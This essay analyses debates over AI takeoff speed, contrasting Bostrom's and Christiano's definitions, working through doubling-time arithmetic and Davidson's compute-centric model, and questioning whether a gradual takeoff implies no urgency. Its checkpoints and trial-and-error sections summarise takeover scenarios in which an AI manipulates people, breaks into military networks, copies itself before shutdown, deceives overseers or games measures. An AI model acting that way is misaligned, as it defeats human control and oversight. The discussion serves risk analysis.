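# Why "slow" AI takeoff is still rapid by historical and institutional standards

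## What "takeoff" means and the different senses of "slow"

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a modest influence on the world to transforming it. People have argued over its speed for nearly two decades. In 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist who expected a gradual takeoff, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk who expected an abrupt one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the debate's standing among transhumanists to that of the Lincoln–Douglas debates. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano later took over the gradualist side. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) gave "slow takeoff" the definition that later writers most often repeat.

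The speed matters because a takeoff of a few days would leave governments and companies with only the laws, staff and safeguards they had already prepared. If it took several decades, they could watch what happened, make mistakes and correct them.

*MIRI Conversations*, a digest of exchanges between Yudkowsky and Christiano, contrasts the "soft" and "hard" pictures of takeoff for newcomers. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the home of Yudkowsky's school of thought.) In the soft picture, investment and capabilities ramp up together. By the time anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), the world already looks strange and output has been growing extremely fast for some years. In the hard picture, AGI arrives abruptly, as a phase change.

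These pictures differ in whether there is a jump. In a continuous takeoff, each new system follows slightly weaker ones with slightly smaller effects. In a sudden takeoff, one system leaps far ahead of all earlier ones within days, weeks or months. Writers on the subject have usually called the continuous takeoff "slow" and the sudden one "fast", but a listener will take "slow" as a statement about time. It could mean that the takeoff takes a long time once it has begun (its duration) or that it is still a long way off. The second meaning concerns timelines, the field's term for forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive.

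Continuity, duration and date can vary independently. Suppose some training method reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) by scale alone, but only with an enormous amount of computing power, and the earliest system that transforms the economy needs a third as much. The industry might take thirty years to obtain the smaller amount and one more year to obtain the larger. This takeoff would be slow in continuity and date, because it has no jump and begins decades from now, but very fast in duration, because it lasts only about a year.

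### Bostrom's scale and Christiano's test

The older of the two standard definitions is based on duration. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Bostrom measures from when a machine reaches about human level to when it becomes superintelligent.

Christiano defines takeoff speed using world output, the total value of goods and services produced in the world in a year. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on. The four years must be over first because otherwise a four-year period that included the one-year doubling would qualify, and every takeoff would count as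 slow.

To see what these intervals mean in ordinary terms, it helps to turn them into growth rates. If output grows at an annual rate g, it has multiplied by (1 + g) to the power T after T years. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Some values, rounded:

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after ten years at that rate |
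|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 times the start |
| 9% | 8 | 2.4 times |
| 19% | 4 | 5.7 times |
| 41% | 2 | 31 times |
| 100% | 1 | 1,024 times |

The top row roughly describes today's world economy. A four-year doubling means the whole world economy grows about six times as fast, and this is the condition for calling a takeoff "slow".

A four-year doubling followed immediately by a one-year doubling takes five years in all. Under Christiano's definition that is a slow takeoff, but on Bostrom's scale it is "moderate", and a "slow" takeoff would last at least a couple of decades. A reader who interprets Christiano's "slow" in Bostrom's sense will therefore overestimate the time available by a factor of four or more.

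Even this comparison is slightly inexact, because Bostrom and Christiano time different things. Bostrom measures the time between two levels of machine intelligence, while Christiano's test considers only economic output. Systems well short of human level might spread through the economy and double world output between 2035 and 2039, with human-level AI following at the end of 2039 and becoming superintelligent three days later. That takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition and fast by Bostrom's. Conversely, human-level AI might arrive in 2030 and take twenty-five years to become superintelligent, while regulation and shortages hold output near its old trend until a sudden doubling at the end. That takeoff would be slow by Bostrom's definition but would fail Christiano's test.

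Other writers have measured takeoff differently. Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff for the foundation Open Philanthropy, measured the time from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could perform all of them. In the summary Open Philanthropy published, he calls the starting point "fairly arbitrary", but says a 5% threshold might reflect a few one-off successes such as automated driving, while at 50% AI might already be having transformative effects. He measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* therefore separates a capabilities takeoff, the speed at which AI improves, from an impact takeoff, the speed at which its effects on some part of the world grow. Deployment decisions and all sorts of bottlenecks affect impact much more than they affect capability.

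The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give an example from a survey of AI researchers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also depends on economic deployment. A casual reader might take these for the same milestone. Sarma and colleagues do not think definitions explain all the disagreement, and they report that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data. But a takeoff measured from the first milestone to the second would be one of the slowest anyone has proposed, and few of the people who argue about takeoff have those two events in mind. Kokotajlo, who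 compared Bostrom's scale with Christiano's test on the website AI Impacts, remarked that the criteria for a takeoff having happened are generally ambiguous, and they still are.

### What the output test does and does not imply

Suppose a takeoff passes Christiano's test. What follows about the calendar? Less than people on either side tend to assume.

In the shortest case, the one-year doubling immediately follows the four-year doubling, so output quadruples in five years. If the economy instead doubles over eight years, then four, two and one, output grows sixteenfold in fifteen years. This longer version is closer to what Christiano had in mind, since he also wanted the eight-year doubling to come before the two-year one.

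The eight-before-two condition excludes some abrupt takeoffs that the four-before-one condition would count as slow. If output grows 3% a year for three years, then 84% in the fourth and 100% in the fifth, it barely doubles over the first four years and doubles again in the fifth. That path satisfies the four-before-one condition read literally, but almost nobody would call it slow, because growth is ordinary until the fourth year. The eight-before-two condition excludes it because no eight-year doubling came before growth jumped.

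The test requires a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, but it sets no upper limit on the time between them. World output could double between 2030 and 2034, settle back to 3% growth for a century, and then double in a single year, and the takeoff would still count as slow. An economy that reached 19% growth and stayed there would be nearly six times as large after ten years without ever doubling in a single year. So the definition of slow does not imply that "even a slow takeoff transforms the world within a decade." To reach that conclusion, one must also assume that growth keeps accelerating once output is doubling every four years.

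If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, a four-year doubling is followed by doublings of two years and one year, for a total of seven years. The pattern must eventually break, because continuing it forever would fit infinitely many doublings into eight years. If each doubling instead takes nine-tenths as long as the one before, the first to take less than a year is the fourteenth after the four-year one, and reaching it takes over thirty years. Growth accelerates on both paths, and both pass the four-before-one test. Christiano did hold the further claim in a moderate form. He thought it would probably take years, rather than months or decades, to get from AI strong enough to produce growth of about 50% a year to AI strong enough to produce 100%. A critic can reject that claim while accepting his definition, or even his prediction of a four-year doubling.

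Passing the test is also different from being continuous, although the literature often uses one as a stand-in for the other. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part starts small and grows much faster than the rest. Its growth hardly shows in the total for a long time, and by the time it does, the AI part may be growing so quickly that the total goes almost directly from its old trend to a one-year doubling. The post only sketches this, but a numerical example can illustrate it. If the rest of the economy grows at 3% a year and the AI part starts from a tiny share and triples each year, world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If the AI part quadruples each year instead, world output does not, and the takeoff counts as fast.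 Both paths are smooth and differ only in steepness.

Yudkowsky expects the test to fail for another reason. In a chat with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he says he mainly expects growth of about 5% a year until the world abruptly ends, with no period of explosive growth for economists to measure. Like Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo doubts that output is the right thing to track, as he argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*.

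He also points out that a process can be continuous in one quantity and not in another, which gradualists have to take seriously. An hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago went critical, it was almost critical but produced very little power. The Wright brothers' prototypes before the Flyer were not machines that flew 80% slower. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, contained only a small amount of new technique relative to earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go-playing strength. He argues that any such history includes a stage that went smoothly, but that inputs can rise smoothly while their effects do not. Christiano's view requires the effects to be smooth, and he expects this chiefly because a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build and a slightly worse AGI would matter almost as much. Anyone who calls takeoff "continuous" should therefore specify which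 quantity they mean.

### The quarrel over the word

Some of the sharpest complaints about the word "slow" have come from people who themselves expect a continuous takeoff. The best known is Davidson's *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, published in 2023 on Planned Obsolescence, the blog of the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper. Davidson was replying to Alexander, who had drawn some optimism from the steady progress from one GPT model to the next and had imagined human-genius-level AI in the 2030s and AI able to kill everyone in the 2040s. Davidson agreed that progress was steady and expected it to stay that way. But he thought it would take less than a year to get from AI that matches expert researchers to AI that could easily overpower humanity, because a company with expert-level AI could run a vast number of copies and set them to AI research. In his compute-centric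 framework, he also estimated about a 15% chance that, even in a continuous scenario, the takeoff from 20% to 100% of tasks lasts under a year.

These are one researcher's estimates, and the model behind them has many uncertain inputs. But even if they are wrong, a curve can be both unbroken and very steep. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander, who came to call his earlier use of "slow takeoff" a mistake, compares such a curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is perfectly gradual from one millimetre to the next but still very steep.

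The LessWrong writer Raemon was blunter in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024). Raemon had long assumed that a slow takeoff was simply one that took more calendar time, and expects policymakers new to the subject to make the same mistake, with real consequences for what they do. Raemon proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, would also accept "soft" and "hard", which have a longer history, and objects to "continuous" and "discontinuous" only on the grounds that people won't reliably use such long words.

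"Soft" is not much clearer than "slow". *MIRI Conversations* uses it for a takeoff without big jumps, while the LessWrong wiki's entry *AI Takeoff* uses it for duration, defining a soft takeoff as one in which an AGI improves itself over years or decades. A later reviewer of Raemon's post had always taken "fast" to describe the slope of the curve, and so read the title differently from its author. That reviewer suggested "rapid" or "gradual" for the takeoff and "soon" or "late" for its onset, which covers duration and date but not jumps. Perhaps no single adjective is enough, and it may be better to name a start, an end and a number of years, a habit Alexander credits to Davidson.

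### Does a continuous takeoff bring large effects sooner?

Raemon's title makes the claim that a "slow" takeoff may be the faster one, which is stronger than saying that the word "slow" confuses people. Christiano made a similar point in 2018, writing that slow takeoff seems to mean "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner".

Alexander gives the simplest argument, a geometrical one, that a slow takeoff will in some sense "necessarily" be faster. Two curves of AI's effect on the world can reach the same height on the same date by different paths. The sudden curve stays nearly flat until just before that date and then shoots up. The continuous curve has to reach the same height without a jump, so it must start rising earlier, and it lies above the sudden curve until they meet. For example, if superintelligence arrives in 2040 on both paths, world output on the sudden path might grow 3%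 a year until then, which would make it about 13% higher in 2039 than in 2035. On the continuous path it would double over those four years, so people living in 2038 would find that path more alarming.

Yudkowsky calls this way of putting it "disingenuous". He says the two sides don't agree on when superintelligence becomes reachable, because that date depends on the same beliefs about how intelligence scales that divide them. People who expect a continuous takeoff usually expect superintelligence later. On the graph he considers correct, the continuous curve starts to rise a little before the sudden curve peaks, then climbs gradually and peaks later. Gradualists expect AI to have large effects before superintelligence arrives, but they usually expect those effects later than people who expect a sudden takeoff do. If the continuous path in the example reaches superintelligence in 2050 and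 its four-year doubling runs from 2045 to 2049, someone in the 2020s would wait longer for large effects than on the sudden path.

I think Yudkowsky is right, and Alexander's "necessarily" holds only if you fix the end date. Cotra concedes this in a footnote to a later post on Planned Obsolescence. She draws her scenarios with the same starting date for comparison, but says that anyone who expects a slower takeoff will probably also expect the first milestone later.

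Raemon's second argument avoids this objection because it doesn't assume that smooth and sharp takeoffs end on the same date. In a smooth takeoff, each generation of AI helps to produce the next, and the money and tools it brings in feed back into the field throughout. In a sharp takeoff, nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. Other things equal, the smooth path should therefore reach the end earlier, and Raemon does "weakly expect" it to be faster on average. The argument could be wrong, depending on how much the earlier systems really help. The effect it describes is opposite to the tendency Yudkowsky describes, and the definitions don't settle which is stronger, so learning that someone expects a continuous takeoff tells you very little about when they expect it.

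In the same post, Cotra suggests that the confusion has recently changed. A decade ago, people who doubted the danger mostly thought AGI was far away. She suspects that many of them now think AGI is a few years off or already here, but that the world will take a very long time to change afterwards. She proposes measuring takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, fit into each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. She writes that even in what specialists call a slow takeoff, the world becomes unrecognisable "within a matter of years". As she reads them, most sceptics expect research to speed up modestly or merely not to slow down, so they expect no takeoff at all.

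This is her impression, and she cites no survey for it. She also warns that people with the shortest timelines, of a year or two, tend to mean something milder by "AGI". A takeoff measured from that milder system is longer than one measured from the day AI can do everything a scientist does, so two people can differ by years over how long the takeoff will last while expecting the same events on the same dates.

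## The inference from "no sudden takeoff" to "no urgency"

People who think the worry about AI is overblown often point out that AI improves step by step, and conclude that there will be time to deal with its dangers as they appear. Set out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The case for alarm assumes a sudden takeoff.
2. The takeoff will be gradual.
3. Gradual change leaves time to respond.
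4. So AI calls for no special urgency.

"Gradual" can mean "without a jump" or "over decades", and the inference confuses the two. The usual evidence for a gradual takeoff is that each model is somewhat better than the last and that weaker systems come into use before stronger ones. This is evidence against a jump, but it doesn't show that the takeoff will last decades. Continuous change leaves time to respond only if it also takes a long time, as the ageing of a population does. Davidson expects continuous progress but still thinks AI could go from matching expert researchers to being able to overpower humanity in under a year.

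Adding the premise that response time (R) is shorter than takeoff duration (D) would repair the argument. Response time is how long an institution takes to notice a problem, decide what to do and put the decision into effect. If a problem is present from the start, the response comes before the takeoff ends when R < D. If the problem first arises s years into the takeoff, the condition becomes s + R < D, and if the first attempt fails and a second takes as long, it becomes s + 2R < D.

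In a seven-year takeoff, world output might double over four years, then over two, then over one. If a problem arises on the first day, an institution that needs three years to deal with it can finish before the four-year doubling is over. If the problem arises at the start of the two-year doubling, the same institution finishes just as the one-year doubling ends, when output has quadrupled since the problem arose.

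Even the repaired argument doesn't quite establish "no urgency". If D is seven years and R is six, the response fits, but only if it starts within the first year. The longest safe delay is D minus R, so a relaxed attitude is justified only if R is much shorter than D. People who think takeoff is thirty years away have a separate reason not to hurry, since preparation can begin before takeoff does. But that reason depends on when takeoff will start, and they would have to defend it with evidence about that.

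The claim that the alarm assumed a sudden takeoff is about half right. The usual story about AI turning against people, as outlined in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025), includes an "intelligence explosion," in which a system improves itself, each improvement helps with the next, and it soon far exceeds human ability. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, gives a broader outline. In it, superhuman AI with bad goals could take control of the future either by destroying humanity rapidly or by gradually gaining power and resources because it is better at getting them. Either route would be enough for the case Grace describes, and ruling out a sudden takeoff removes most of the support for only the rapid one.

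### LeCun and the jet engine

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a well-known critic of AI alarm, comes close to moving from one sense of "gradual" to the other. His reasoning appears in *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025), a study of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast. The study used language models to extract chains of reasoning from 463 transcripts, with two models working separately and a third merging their results. The models listed the premises each speaker stated and the unstated premises needed for the conclusion to follow.

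The models extracted three stated premises from LeCun's interview, namely that artificial general intelligence will come through incremental progress across several abilities, that society will improve its guardrails as systems become more capable, and that jet engines became safe through decades of small improvements. LeCun concluded that a sudden, uncontrollable superintelligence that wipes out humanity is implausible. The models linked his premises to this conclusion by adding two unstated ones, that AI safety will develop as safety did in other complex technologies and that gradual development allows time for it. The wording is the models', so LeCun should not be held to it too strictly. But a second extraction, in the study's supplement, lists a similar claim as a stated premise, that people will first have systems about as smart as a cat and can add guardrails as they work up from there.

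The comparison with the jet engine may confuse continuity with duration. Engineers made jet engines safe through a long series of small changes, which took decades partly because each change meant building and testing a physical machine. If AI also improves through a long series of small changes, the time between them need not be as long. Forty improvements would take about forty years at one a year, but a little over three years at one a month. LeCun would need a reason to expect long intervals as well. He does say that general intelligence requires advances in world modelling, memory, reasoning and planning, but that is a reason to expect it to arrive late, not a reason to expect slow progress afterwards.

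LeCun has a better defence that doesn't rely on calendar time. In the supplement's version, a better turbojet is a safer one, and a more useful AI system is a more controllable one. If that is right, developers will fix each version's faults before building the next, and the response will take one product cycle, however short the cycle gets. The absence of a jump may be enough for corrections of this kind, but not for those that need a new law or a retrained workforce, which don't get faster when the product cycle does. LeCun's argument is therefore much stronger on engineering faults than on anything a legislature has to settle, and his case is too uncertain to count as a clear example of the confusion.

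Speed may also matter less to the wider dispute than LeCun's interview suggests. Across the podcast, Truong and colleagues trace disagreement about extinction mainly to whether advanced systems will have properties their designers can't anticipate. When they compare LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible, they trace the dispute to controllability in the main analysis but to three questions in the supplement: whether capability will arrive gradually enough for guardrails to keep up, whether good AI systems could counter rogue ones, and whether people would get a second chance after a failure. Two runs on the same interview gave different answers, which is a reason to be careful with either. Still, a critic who came to expect a short takeoff could continue to reject the danger for other reasons.

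### Critics who expect decades, or no takeoff

Other critics, including the best known, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, say openly that change will take a long time. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to them, lists as their first thesis that "advanced AI, once it exists, will be slow to diffuse". Whether they are right depends on the history of earlier technologies, but they are not switching between two meanings. Their prediction does bear on how long people have to respond.

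Cotra thinks many of the unworried now expect AGI soon but slow change afterwards. If she is right, they belong in the same group. In her Planned Obsolescence post, she calls the disagreement "secretly still mostly about timelines", except that the disputed date is now when batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft start to improve much faster.

She measures how many years of old-style technical progress happen in each calendar year, and applies this measure to a world in which AI fully automates the intellectual side of science in mid-2028. On the classic fast view, AI that fully automates AI research becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. Then, within months, weeks or even days, the AI produces technologies that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft.

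In what specialists call a slow takeoff, AI also improves AI in an accelerating loop, but the loop requires machines to take over the whole chain of physical production behind AI. That takes years instead of months, and signs of it appear in the physical world before anyone has a fully automated scientist. Sceptics who expect no takeoff see AGI as just the next invention that keeps growth in the richest countries at 2% a year for a while longer, or raises it by half a percentage point.

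Her measure also shows why these sceptics feel no urgency. Suppose a government needs three years to pass a law and put it into force. If technology advances 1.2 times as fast as before, the law arrives after 3.6 years' worth of change at the old pace, which lawmakers have coped with many times. If technology advances ten times as fast, the law arrives after thirty years' worth. Cotra applies the same reasoning to rivalry between states. If a six-month lead in AI turned into a lead of centuries in weapons, it would probably let one country impose its will on the rest. For the same reason, she favours slowing AI down if that gives people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they face that of 2200.

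Cotra names no sceptics, but her description fits Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably well. It fits LeCun less well, at least in the podcast chains, where the argument is about guardrails and control and includes no forecast of how fast physical technology will advance. If Cotra is even roughly right about the other sceptics, they disagree with the safety researchers about how much automated science would do. They haven't misunderstood the word "slow", so clearer definitions won't settle the disagreement.

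Grace partly fits in this group, but she describes a takeoff lasting decades without predicting one. Her post lists gaps in the case for extinction risk and sketches what the world might look like if each gap turned out to matter. On speed, she questions two common arguments for very rapid growth in machine intelligence. The first is that AI will improve AI in a feedback loop. Grace answers that feedback loops run at very different rates. Technology already helps improve technology, for example, and nobody calls that an explosion. The second is that small differences between human and ape brains produce enormous differences in achievement, so a small step past human level would do the same. She doubts that this carries over to AI, since some of the brain differences may have helped people mainly by letting them communicate.

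She adds that people often credit a single clever mind with what whole societies do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the famously brilliant John von Neumann. A system somewhat smarter than any person might therefore make a large difference to one project and still be far behind the rest of science.

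None of this gives a timescale in years. Her rejection of superintelligence "in minutes" is compatible with a takeoff of eighteen months. She mentions decades elsewhere, when she points out that the danger depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total. In her scenario, AI labour starts as a minuscule fraction of the world's mental work, and "in several decades it is most of the cognitive labor", by which time people have had long experience with its attempts to gain power.

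How long that would take depends on the doubling time. If AI systems begin by doing a thousandth as much mental work as people, and the amount people do stays constant, AI catches up after about ten doublings. That takes thirty years if AI's work doubles every three years, ten if it doubles every year and five if it doubles every six months. None of these paths includes a sudden jump. Grace's scenario, in which people have a long time to learn to handle AI, requires something near the slowest path, and she doesn't argue that this path is the most likely. She still concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she can't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

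### The checkpoints argument

Some critics think people could respond in time to a takeoff of almost any speed. When Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was asked about extinction in 2016, he replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He added that they would then turn the computers off. If he was right, even a takeoff of a few weeks would leave enough time, because switching off a computer takes minutes. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent and tamperproof computer was "don't build one". By 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of what malicious people might do with it.

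Blake Richards and three co-authors made the case at more length in a 2023 essay. They argued that a superintelligence would have every reason to keep people alive, because it would need them to supply its energy, chips and data centres. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy. In their view that is a long way off, and people could stop and reconsider at each of the many milestones on the way.

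Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks into the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They offer it as a plausible reconstruction and don't claim that any one critic holds every step. Its premise is that a superintelligent AI can threaten humanity only after the world has passed several checkpoints. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, fully automate the economy, let it access weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down once it became a threat. Since people can intervene at each checkpoint, the conclusion is that they can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

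The philosophers agree that people's choices matter, and note that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development applied the same idea. But they find every checkpoint after the arrival of superintelligence unconvincing. Such a system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. They find the checkpoint before superintelligence exists more convincing, but it requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and to cooperate in not building it. Models have shown abilities that nobody predicted, tools for inspecting their inner workings can mislead, and competition rewards companies for playing down the risks. No leading AI company joined the pause.

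Some of these objections weaken if the takeoff is continuous. The scenario in which an AI outwits everyone depends on the system being far beyond human ability and on people having nothing comparable. In a continuous takeoff, weaker systems come first, and any that tried the same tricks would be less skilful and would sometimes get caught. Defenders would also have AI systems that were nearly as capable. Unpredicted abilities are less of a problem when each new model is only a little better than the last, although a smooth rise in general ability could still hide a sudden gain in one dangerous skill.

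The shutdown checkpoint, on the other hand, may get harder to use. Swoboda and colleagues imagine a superintelligence embedding itself so deeply in power grids and banks that turning it off would disrupt society. A gradual takeoff could produce the same dependence without any plotting by the AI. Grid operators and banks would install the systems themselves over several years because the systems worked, and each year turning them off would become more disruptive. Full automation of the economy, another checkpoint, has a similar problem. Firms would hand over one task after another for ordinary business reasons, and nobody would ever have to decide whether to automate the economy as a whole.

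The objection about cooperation doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff. The companies ignored the call for a pause while progress was gradual and, as the philosophers point out, the technology's economic benefits were still limited. Larger benefits would make a pause more expensive.

The checkpoints also need to be far enough apart. Five checkpoints spread evenly over a seven-year takeoff would be about seventeen months apart, so an institution that needs three years to act would still be dealing with the first when the third arrived. Schmidt's off switch is fast enough, but an international agreement not to build something probably isn't. How reassuring the argument is therefore depends heavily on which kind of intervention people would need.

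### Whether people could learn from their mistakes

Much of the optimism about gradual change rests on the expectation that people will learn by trial and error, noticing when a system misbehaves and making the next one better. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, doubt that this will keep working, even if takeoff is gradual. They expect people to go on building more capable systems because some of the things people want are very hard to get, such as preventing all disease or winning an election, which gets harder once the other side also has a powerful AI. They argue that the tasks people set will at some point be harder than disempowering humanity, and that systems able to do them will be dangerous unless alignment, the work of getting AI to do what people intend, has kept up.

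Grace suggested that people would avoid systems that cause harm. Jenner and Treutlein accept that few would knowingly deploy a disastrous one, but they see two ways trial and error could fail. People might not notice that things are going badly and drift into a world with little of value left. Or the methods for controlling AI might work well up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail, with no chance to try again.

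In the discussion under the response, one of the two said that most of the reasons to expect this breakdown also apply to a slow takeoff. A system that deceives its overseers hides the errors they need to learn from. A system that pursues a measure in place of what people wanted produces good figures while the real outcome gets worse. Humans might own the whole economy on paper and still find it increasingly hard to get what they want from it. More time helps with these problems only if people use it to develop better ways to detect them.

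A commenter objected that the level of ability an AI would need to take over would keep rising, because people would gain experience and could use AI systems to keep other AI systems in check. Another person replied that AI would probably improve much faster than people's skill in handling it. Safety would therefore depend mostly on using AI to supervise AI, which nobody yet knew how to do well enough. The two sides seem to disagree about whether this can work. If AI can reliably check AI, responses get faster as capability grows, and even a short takeoff might be manageable. Otherwise, a longer takeoff mostly gives undetected faults more time to build up. The same commenter thought a takeoff of under six months was unlikely, but was still quite worried that society might adapt too slowly even with years of gradual progress and clear warning signs.

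### The case for starting early

Someone can also expect a slow takeoff and want it to begin soon. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is associated with the view that this is the safest combination. If AI arrives early, while computing power is still scarce, developers have to wait for new chips before they can run it on an enormous scale. If it arrives late, the chips may already be there, and a new method could use them all at once. A slow takeoff also gives people years to learn from real systems what goes wrong and how to fix it.

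Suppose an early takeoff would run from 2030 to 2037, and a late one from 2035 to 2037, going faster because more chips would have accumulated by then. The early start gives people seven years with increasingly powerful AI, while the late start gives them five more years to prepare without it and then two very hectic ones. Anyone who thinks safety research needs real systems to study should prefer the early start, but someone who thinks the main task is to pass laws and negotiate treaties before the pressure begins might prefer the late one. If the late takeoff lasted four years instead of two, it would end in 2039, so starting early would leave the world two fewer years before takeoff ended.

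The argument also assumes that starting early doesn't speed up the supply of chips. If companies spend the money from the first profitable systems on far more computing power, the shortage that was supposed to keep the takeoff slow will not last. Even if it does last, starting early is safer only because of what people learn during the takeoff, so anyone who recommends it on these grounds has to want the safety work done during that time.

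## How long a takeoff lasts in models with feedback from AI to AI research

How many years people would have to learn during a takeoff depends largely on how much AI speeds up its own development. Christiano argues against a jump on the grounds that slightly worse systems come first and matter almost as much. He thinks the history of technology mostly fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The objection he takes most seriously is that chimpanzees are close relatives of ours and do no science, so an AI just short of human level might be nearly useless too. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science, whereas developers will train every system to be useful. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

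A slightly worse AGI could do AI research. Some people expect a jump because AGI will improve itself, but Christiano answers that a weaker system will already have been doing so, only more slowly. On this view there is no jump, but progress will already be speeding up when AGI arrives. His argument doesn't establish how many years the process takes, and several researchers have since built models to estimate it.

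### Davidson's model, step by step

Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy starts from a quantity he calls effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the software. If the algorithms of 2025 need a tenth as many arithmetic operations as those of 2020 to reach the same result, one operation in 2025 counts as ten. For the largest training run in the world, this gives:

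effective compute = software quality × operations per dollar × dollars spent

The three factors multiply, so their growth rates add.

Davidson then links each level of effective compute to the share of cognitive tasks that AI could do, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. He counts AI as able to do a task if organisations could profitably automate it within a year of making that a priority. In his central scenario, AI that can do 20% of the tasks requires a training run of 10^32 operations with 2020-quality software. AI that can do all of them requires 10^36, a gap of four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000.

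As Open Philanthropy's summary explains, he first estimated how long this would take without help from AI. He assumes that investors "wake up" when AI can do about 6% of tasks, and that world spending on AI computation then doubles about every three years. He also assumes that companies devote a growing fraction of the world's AI chips to the largest training run, up to a limit. That run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and about 0.4 later. At an average of 0.5, four orders of magnitude take eight years. A more detailed version, with further bottlenecks, takes about twelve.

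AI shortens this by three routes. It does part of the research on algorithms and part of the research on chips, and it raises world output, which leaves more money to spend on training. To see how strong the effect is, suppose AI takes over half of all research tasks. People can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it. If AI keeps pace on its own half, the total amount of research doubles. With many more copies, AI can do far more than keep pace, but the tasks left to people then hold back the total. In Davidson's model, if AI does a share x of the tasks, yearly research rises by a factor between these two values:

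1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)³

Automating 20% of tasks multiplies research by 1.25 to about 2, automating half multiplies it by 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64. The upper value in each range assumes unlimited AI labour and uses his best guess about how much the remaining human tasks slow research. Most of the speedup therefore comes late in the takeoff, and it is partly offset because each improvement takes more research than the one before. In the central scenario, feedback cuts the takeoff from twelve years to about five.

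To avoid relying on one set of inputs, Davidson ran the model many times with values drawn from wide ranges. The median fell to about three years, partly because AI research might be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. He then adjusted the results by eye to allow for jumps that the model can't represent and for delays in training and deployment that it leaves out. The table gives the results in years before and after this adjustment. "Whole economy" is the time from AI that can do 20% of all cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, and "AI research" is the same measure for research on software and chips.

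| Chance that takeoff is shorter than this | Model, whole economy | Davidson's view, whole economy | Model, AI research | Davidson's view, AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives rough probabilities for the length of a takeoff measured across the whole economy: about 10% for under three months, 25% for under one year, 50% for under three years and 80% for under ten. It warns that the three-month figure is especially shaky. Counting from the automation of AI research instead, it gives 10% for under one year, 30% for under three years and 70% for under ten. These takeoffs are longer because the count starts earlier. The paper predicts that by the time AI can do 20% of the tasks in the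 economy, it will be doing more than 20% of AI research, and the feedback will already be well under way.

These figures also cover only the time until AI matches people at everything, so they exclude the further step to superintelligence, which Davidson expects to take less than a year.

Davidson based some of his inputs on data. He fitted past spending on chip research to past improvements and found that each doubling of total spending had brought roughly five doublings in operations per dollar. For software, he found about 1.25 doublings, from much poorer records. But nobody had measured the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do everything. Davidson noticed that GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and guessed that two more steps of that size might close the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size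 and ability suggested about two. He settled on four and thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

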